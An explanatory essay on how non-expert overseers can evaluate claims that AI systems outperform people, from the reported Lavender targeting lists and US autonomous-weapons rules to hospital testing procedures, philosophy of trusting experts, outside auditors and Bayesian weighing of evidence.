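In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on an Israeli system called Lavender. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the report, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it about 90% accurate. The army then authorised wide use of Lavender's lists, which at their peak contained about 37,000 people.

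The Israeli military denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is legitimate. Outsiders can't inspect the system or how analysts verify targets, so they can't tell which account is more accurate.

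Even if Abraham's sources were right about the 90%, it would have been weak support for the way they say the army used the lists. A sample of several hundred gives a small margin of error, about 3 or 4 points either way. But the figure is the share of selected people who were correctly identified, which depends on how common militants are among the people the system rates and on the score needed to get on the list.

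Abraham's sources said that the army changed that threshold, which changed the length of the list. People added by a lower threshold have lower scores, so a larger share of them are likely to be mistakes. To use invented numbers, if 10% of the first 10,000 names are wrong and 30% of the next 10,000 are, the error rate for the whole list is 20%. An officer who still quoted the 10% from the original check would understate the error rate by half.

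The sources also said that when the army defined Hamas operatives more broadly, the system began to select police officers and civil defence workers. Such a selection could pass a check for links to Hamas even if the army could not lawfully attack that person. Checking more names against the same definition wouldn't reveal the problem.

A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 wrongly selected people on a list of 37,000. Whether analysts caught those mistakes would depend on how carefully they looked. Some of the sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, while the military said its analysts conduct independent examinations.

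### What US rules require of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment, its data inputs and how people use it. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from what officials approved.

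That list covers all three kinds of shift, but it leaves a lot to judgement because the directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence" or "substantially". The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. And the directive applies only to weapon systems, so it might not cover a database that suggests people for analysts to investigate, even if an air strike follows.

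The rules may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if a revision cut testing short (Gallego, 2026). In late July Just Security still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. NOTUS reports that a Senate bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes its prospects as uncertain.

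Written rules also need people to apply them. The directive gives much of this work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which had 173 weapon programmes to oversee in 2025. That year the defence secretary cut nearly 100 of its civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The remaining staff told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that they had to oversee more programmes, some outside their expertise, and warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes another watchdog report, from October, on military AI projects that don't always closely follow those guidelines. An overseer who hears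 that a weapon complies with the directive should therefore ask to see the tests.

### People get worse too

It would be unfair to compare software tested in the snow with analysts who worked in the sun. Like software, human experts learn from particular cases and can perform worse when the cases change.

A change in how common the targets are can by itself change how often people miss them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. The vehicle calculation was therefore too simple in assuming that the analysts' error rates stay fixed. If military vehicles became very rare, the analysts might miss far more than 10% of them, while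 the software would apply the same threshold to every photograph.

The overseer therefore needs to know whose performance falls further. Here are some invented results for both sides under two new conditions:

| | Original test | Snow | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 97% | 85% | 90% |
| Analysts | 94% | 91% | 80% |

Snow lowers the software's accuracy by 12 points and the analysts' by 3, so the analysts become the better choice. Smoke lowers the software's accuracy by 7 points and the analysts' by 14. Someone who monitored only the software would see its accuracy fall in smoke, switch it off and give the work to analysts who were even less accurate.

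Neither people nor AI systems always cope better when conditions differ from those in testing. A person who has never seen a snow-covered lorry knows what snow is and can allow for it, or can say that the picture is too unclear to judge. But a system trained on a million winter photographs may do better in snow than an analyst who has spent her career looking at pictures of deserts.

### When the system itself changes

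A new version of a system can produce different results even on the same cases. Validations of Epic's first sepsis model don't show how accurate the second is. Since Epic trains the second on each hospital's own data, two hospitals that both have "version 2" are using different models. A good result at one hospital is encouraging for the other, but it isn't a test of the other's model.

An update that raises average accuracy can still introduce new mistakes. Suppose the old version gets 70 cases in 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 50 wrong. The update might have fixed 50 mistakes and introduced 30. Staff who had learned when to overrule the old version may not catch the 30 new mistakes, because they occur in the kinds of cases the system used to handle reliably. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that an update can make an AI system more accurate and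 still make the people who work with it perform worse.

Repeating the whole evaluation after every update would take a lot of work, but an overseer can first run both versions on the same recent cases. If they give the same answer in 980 cases out of 1,000, the system's accuracy on those cases can't have changed by more than 2 percentage points. A specialist then needs to examine only the other 20 to see whether the new version is better. If the versions disagree on 200 cases, the earlier evaluation is of little use for judging the new one.

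None of this is possible if the developer changes the system without telling anyone. The White House memorandum instructs agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A hospital could ask for a similar clause in its contract. Systems still need updates, because one that never changes will gradually become outdated as the conditions it is used in change. The 2023 directive requires developers to show that they can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, but it also requires the military to test later changes to make sure that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

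### A procedure for the overseer

Suppose a hospital is considering a diagnostic system that outperformed doctors in a published trial. The manager responsible isn't a doctor, but she can do most of the following herself and hire specialists to judge the cases.

1. List the differences between the trial and the hospital. She should compare the patients, the equipment, the people who enter the data, the version of the system and the definition of a correct diagnosis. She should also ask whether anybody would gain by fooling the system. An insurer's fraud detector has opponents, but a cancer detector usually doesn't.

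2. Test the system on local cases. For a few weeks, it can produce answers that the staff don't see. This matters because if doctors act on a correct warning and prevent sepsis, the warning will later look like a false alarm. The hospital's doctors should diagnose the same patients, so that she can see how well both sides do under local conditions. She should include enough patients from any group where mistakes would be especially serious, even if that group is small.

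3. Monitor the system in use. The cheapest measure is how often it flags a patient, which requires no correct answers and would have shown the change in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began. It won't reveal every problem, since a system can flag the usual number of patients and pick the wrong ones. Specialists should therefore also check a random sample of cases, including some that the system didn't flag.

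4. Decide in advance what will trigger a retest. Some triggers are events, such as a software update, a new scanner or a new disease. Others are numbers. Suppose specialists check 50 random cases a week and the system normally gets 5% wrong. If the trigger is 7 or more mistakes in a week, it will go off by chance only about once every 85 weeks. If the error rate rises to 15%, there is a 64% chance that it will go off in the first week and an 87% chance that it will do so within two.

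She should also decide what the hospital will do during a retest. The hospital may only need to restrict the system to the cases it still handles well, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway rides but kept its cars on city streets. If nobody knows which cases those are, the hospital can go back to its doctors, provided their results haven't fallen even further.

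## Relying on outside evaluators and reaching a verdict

The hospital manager can count flags and schedule retests herself, but she needs specialists to tell her which diagnoses were right. Most overseers depend on other people far more than she does. They run no tests themselves and read only a tester's findings, or just the headline. They then have to judge whether the tester is competent, and someone who knows no radiology can't easily judge a person who tests radiology systems. They could ask an expert on evaluation, but they would need a way to judge that expert too.

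### Levy's case against the criteria

One of Goldman's five kinds of evidence is appraisal by "meta-experts", people who can judge experts. Levy replies that people who disagree about which experts to trust will probably also disagree about which meta-experts to trust.

He argues that Goldman's other criteria, such as agreement among experts, also demand knowledge that novices lack. Climate sceptics often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know whether the scientists rely on one another too much. Some reliance is healthy, since a biologist has to accept a great deal of evolutionary theory on trust, but the right amount differs from field to field, and only someone who knows the field well can judge it.

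Credentials don't settle long disputes either, because both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a prominent ally of the climate sceptics, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. And when a novice points out that an oil company paid for a sceptic's research, the sceptic can reply that climate scientists need grants. Levy thinks the two kinds of money aren't equally corrupting, but that it takes expertise to see why.

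Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question in someone else's field, as when a virologist decides whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Trespassers are usually much less reliable than experts in that field. Levy argues that novices who use Goldman's criteria to settle a dispute between experts are doing much the same thing with even less training, so they have no reason to expect to do better.

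Levy accepts that people use the criteria all the time and often learn the truth that way. But he thinks the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor, and someone who thinks the universities are corrupt will trust the professor's critics, even though both have checked credentials. Similarly, whether a manager believes the trial in a medical journal or the figures in the developer's brochure depends on which source the manager already trusts.

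### Judging experts at second hand

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is much more hopeful. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser can judge scientists at second hand by asking three things about them:

- Are they experts? She ranks people from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the field.
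- Are they honest? Conflicts of interest and misleading quotations count against them.
- Do they answer to other experts? People who avoid peer review, or repeat a claim after someone has refuted it, do not.

The novice then looks for a consensus among the people who pass.

A novice can sometimes answer the third question without knowing the subject. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats the claim. Anyone can see that this is not a reply. But Anderson grants that if the denier had falsely said the fossils were reptiles, that would have had the form of a rational reply. A language model nearly always produces something with the form of a reply, so this test will seldom catch one. The test works better on evaluators, because a novice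 can look up whether they have answered their critics and corrected their published scores.

Anderson tried her criteria on climate change, using only what she could find with a web search and a few clicks. One survey found that 97% of climatologists who actively publish on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A rival petition had 31,072 signers, but only 3,697 of them claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. Her test is a good answer to the claim that novices can't find the relevant facts.

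Anderson also describes an experiment that supports Levy's view. Researchers showed people photographs of supposed climate authors along with strong academic credentials, which were the same whichever position the author took. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 86% accepted an author as a trustworthy expert if he said the risk from warming was low, but only 23% did if he said it was high. Among people with the opposite values, 51% accepted him if he said the risk was low and 89% if he said it was high. Anderson concludes that people can judge experts but often lack the disposition to do so, and she blames partisan media and segregated social circles more than the criteria.

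A buyer of diagnostic software may have less of her identity at stake than a voter does. She is more likely to find that experts have not yet reached a consensus, because the system is three months old. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, gives the same advice for cases where specialists in one field are split over new evidence, as British and American health bodies were over COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. The buyer can suspend judgement, but patients still need diagnoses, so in practice she will keep using the comparator until the evidence improves.

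### Anchoring trust in a record

Goldman answers the regress differently, by starting with a few experts whose records novices can check. Once an astronomer has correctly predicted eclipses, novices can reasonably think that the students she trained have some of her knowledge, and that her opinion of other astronomers is worth having. A few verified records can therefore support trust in many other experts. Goldman adds that some experts are better at passing on their skill, or stricter about whom they certify, so it helps to know something about the training.

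This seems right, and it limits Levy's argument, because a novice who has seen an eclipse happen when predicted has more to go on than the trust she already had. But Goldman's chain can fail even if everyone's record is public and accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists of varying skill who were trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin once per round, and most also moved their opinions towards those of the people with the best records so far.

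These communities ended up less accurate than scientists who formed their opinions alone, and a scientist's recognition became a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Some scientists with good early records had only been lucky, and others copied them before anyone could tell. Once everybody held similar opinions, their later predictions were too alike for the records to separate good scientists from bad ones.

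When the scientists ignored one another for the first 50 rounds, accuracy rose well above the original level once they began to listen. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped less. A simulation about coins can't show how common the problem is among real evaluators, but something similar could happen among hospitals. One respected hospital might buy a system after a promising month, and ten others might follow its example. A buyer at a twelfth hospital would then see eleven endorsements that rest on one month of data. That buyer should ask each hospital what it found in its own patients.

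### Which links a novice can inspect

Suppose an evaluator reports that a system diagnoses skin cancer better than dermatologists do. The manager can rely on this only if several things are true:

1. The evaluator tested the version she would be buying. She can compare version numbers.
2. The evaluator published all the results. She can look for a list of tests declared in advance.
3. The system had not seen the cases before. She can compare the dates of the cases and of the training.
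4. The specialists who supplied the reference answers were competent. This is the hardest to check, because it is the novice/expert problem again.

She can get some evidence about the fourth by testing the specialists. Suppose the hospital has 100 old cases in which a biopsy settled the diagnosis. It sends the specialists the photographs with a diagnosis for each, 20 of them deliberately wrong, and withholds the biopsy results. If the specialists find 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly challenge only 4 of the other 80 diagnoses, she has good evidence that they can check diagnoses in this kind of case, and she only had to count to get it. They may take more care than usual if they suspect a test, so it is best to mix the altered cases in with ordinary work.

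Small doubts about each link add up. If she is 95% sure of each of the four, and the doubts are independent, she should be only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% sure that the whole chain holds. Suppose a sound evaluation would favour the system 90% of the time if it is better than the dermatologists and 9% of the time if it isn't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 10. But suppose that an evaluation with a broken link favours the system 90% of the time whether or not it is better. The chance of a favourable result for a system that isn't better rises to

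0.81 × 0.09 + 0.19 × 0.90 ≈ 24%,

and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.90/0.24, or about 3.7. A better test would barely raise that number. She would gain more by checking the links.

### Outside evaluators in late 2026

Levy proposes building institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise. When markets grew too large for buyers to know every seller, buyers came to rely partly on trade associations and stock exchanges instead of personal reputation. Early versions of such institutions exist for AI, but most examine safety rather than competence.

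Governments run some outside evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These agencies concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis come closer to what an overseer needs, because they measure how well models do on set tasks. Hospitals come even closer when they test a product on their own patients, as Michigan's did with the sepsis model.

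Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its safety duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. The act limits "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed certain crimes without human supervision or escaped control, so the definition would not cover a model that misdiagnosed thousands of patients one at a time.

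The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. But the auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days. A novice can check these documents for the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest.

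The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is looser. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding" and gives the end of December as the deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors before they settle the standards.

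| Evaluator | Main question | Who pays | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Could the model help cause serious harm? | Taxpayers | Largely what developers agree to give |
| Independent testers | How well does it do on set tasks? | Varies, so ask | Often the same as a customer's |
| Hospitals testing a product | How well does it do on our patients? | The hospital or a research funder | Their own patients' records and the system's answers |
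| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Did the developer meet its safety duties? | The developer | All material reasonably necessary |
| Auditors under the accord | Are the models and internal controls safe? | The companies that hire them | Whatever the companies agree to |

An overseer who hears that a system has "passed an independent audit" should therefore ask what the auditor checked. A clean Illinois audit would be a reason to think that the developer keeps its safety promises, but almost no evidence that its model reads scans better than a radiologist.

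The regress also applies to auditors. Illinois requires them to have "demonstrated competence", but the developer is the first to judge who has it. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit developers. Novices would then have to trust the licensing office, but one public office is easier to watch than dozens of private auditors.

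### Combining the evidence

Once the findings are in, the manager needs to weigh them together. One way is to start with the odds that the system is better than her doctors at the stated task, then multiply by the likelihood ratio of each finding. Suppose she starts at even odds and has three findings:

| Finding | Chance of it if the system is better | Chance of it if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
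|---|---|---|---|
| It outscores doctors on a benchmark | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| It does better than her doctors in a local trial | 80% | 16% | 5 |
| An outside tester recommends it | 60% | 30% | 2 |

If the findings are conditionally independent, the odds are 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. But suppose she learns that the outside tester used the benchmark's reference answers. Errors in those answers that favor the system would make both the benchmark result and the tester's recommendation too favorable. In the worst case, the recommendation adds no evidence beyond the benchmark result, and the odds are 3 × 5 = 15 to 1, or 94%. If the tester also did some checks of its own, the right figure is between 94% and 97%.

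Unfavourable findings go into the same calculation. Suppose a specialist notices that the system keeps missing one rare disease, and this is four times as likely if the system isn't better overall as if it is. The odds that the system is better then fall from 30 to 7.5.

The starting odds matter as much as any finding. Starting at even odds is generous if developers often make such claims and few hold up. If only one in ten holds up, she should start at 1 to 9, and the same three findings raise the odds to 30 to 9, or 77%.

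Nobody knows these likelihood ratios exactly, but writing them down lets her see which guess her decision depends on. If changing the 5 to a 3 would change her mind, she should extend the local trial before she decides.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Whether 15 to 1 is enough depends on what happens if she is wrong. Suppose switching to the system would prevent 10 serious errors in the first year if it is better than the doctors, but would cause 200 if it isn't, because it would be missing a common cancer. Switching does more good than harm on average only if the odds that the system is better exceed 200/10, or 20 to 1. She should therefore switch at 30 to 1 but not at 15 to 1, so taking the shared reference answers into account changes her decision.

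She can lower the required odds by making the decision easier to reverse. If checks on a random sample of patients would expose the fault within three months, the hospital could switch back after about 50 extra errors instead of 200. The required odds would then fall to 5 to 1, and she could go ahead on either calculation. Switching back would not help the patients affected by those 50 errors, so this approach works best where someone can correct the mistakes, as a bank can by refunding a wrongly charged fee. A commander who relies on software to choose targets can switch it off but can't take back a strike, so he should ask for much stronger evidence.

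Keeping the doctors can also harm patients. If the system is better, each year of delay allows 10 serious errors that it would have prevented. An overseer who demands odds of 1,000 to 1 for every decision risks exposing patients to those errors.

### Replacing one's judgement or adding to it

Even if the evidence is strong enough and the hospital adopts the system, a doctor still has to decide what to do when she disagrees with it. Preemption is the view that she should replace her own reasons with the system's answer. Lange instead defends the total-evidence view, on which she should weigh the answer as one strong reason along with her own.

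The argument for preemption comes from track records. In the earlier example, the expert was right 80% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, with independent errors. They disagreed on 23 questions in 100, and the AI was right on 19 of those. If the expert always adopts the AI's answer, she is right 95% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a fifth of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gains about one right answer per 100 questions and loses about four, so her accuracy falls to 92%.

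Lange makes three objections, and argues that each is stronger against AI than against human authorities:

- An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. Users of an AI system with an impressive record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- People who always defer can get stuck with a bad authority. That is harder to notice when algorithms also shape what they read.
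- Many systems give an answer without reasons. A doctor who drops her own reasoning and gets none in return has nothing left to build on.

The first objection is the most convincing. A system that processes only the scan can't take into account a fall that the patient mentioned on the way in. The third is more about understanding than accuracy, but it also matters in practice, because a doctor who stops reasoning about scans will slowly lose the ability to notice when the system fails. Lange counts the need for doctors to stay in practice in favour of the total-evidence view.

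The two views are closer than they sound. If the expert in the example weighed the evidence correctly, she would side with the AI in all 23 disagreements, just as preemption requires, only with less confidence. The views recommend different actions only when she knows something that makes this case unlike the average one. Lange would defer by default, with four grounds for holding back:

1. A question outside the validated domain. A novice can check this against the stated limits of the claim.
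2. Bias or recurring errors. The hospital's own log of mistakes is the best place to look.
3. Disagreement from a comparably reliable authority. A second model that tends to make the same mistakes will rarely disagree, so its silence means little.
4. Reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The fourth ground is the easiest to abuse, because nearly everyone who disagrees with a machine thinks they have noticed something it missed. The people in the hotel review experiment presumably thought so too, and they made the AI's results worse. A stricter version would count only facts that were missing from the system's input, such as the patient's fall. Lange suggests giving the system the new information and asking again. If its answer doesn't change, a doctor who has a poor record when overruling it should probably accept the answer.

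The choice between the two views hardly matters to a true novice, because she has no medical reasons of her own to weigh. The first three grounds are more useful to her. Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for deference, though narrow medical imaging systems can come close.

Neither view implies that she should let the system decide what matters. In Watson's example, a surgeon recommends an operation that would relieve a patient's pain but keep him from his grandchildren for six months. The patient can accept everything the surgeon says about the operation and still refuse it. Estlund's question of who has the right to decide for other people also remains open, however accurate the system is.

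### A checklist for the verdict

An overseer can answer these questions in writing, in order. She should answer the first two before she sees any results.

1. What exactly is the claim? Name the version, task, range of cases, comparator, measure and relative harm of each kind of error.
2. What odds do the stakes require, and how quickly could we notice and undo a mistake?
3. Who evaluated the system, who paid, what could they see, and did they publish everything they planned to?
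4. Did the system and the comparator face the same cases under fair conditions?
5. Could luck, leaked questions, shortcuts or wrong reference answers explain the difference?
6. Which results can we check ourselves, from outcomes or from cases with known answers?
7. Do the results cover our own cases and users, including any small group for whom errors are especially serious?
8. Which findings rest on the same data, experts or reference answers? Count those as little more than one.
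9. Do the combined odds reach the level set in question 2?

There are three possible verdicts:

- **Shown superior within stated limits.** The odds reach the required level. Rely on the system for the cases in the claim, defer by default, and write down what will trigger a retest.
- **Not shown.** The odds fall short in both directions. Keep the comparator for now, and run whichever test would move the odds most. The system may well be better. In the example with odds of 15 to 1 and a required 20 to 1, it probably is.
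- **Shown inferior.** The evidence that the comparator does better is strong enough to act on. Don't let the system replace the comparator on these cases. It may still be useful as a second opinion if it makes different mistakes, and a new version deserves a new test.
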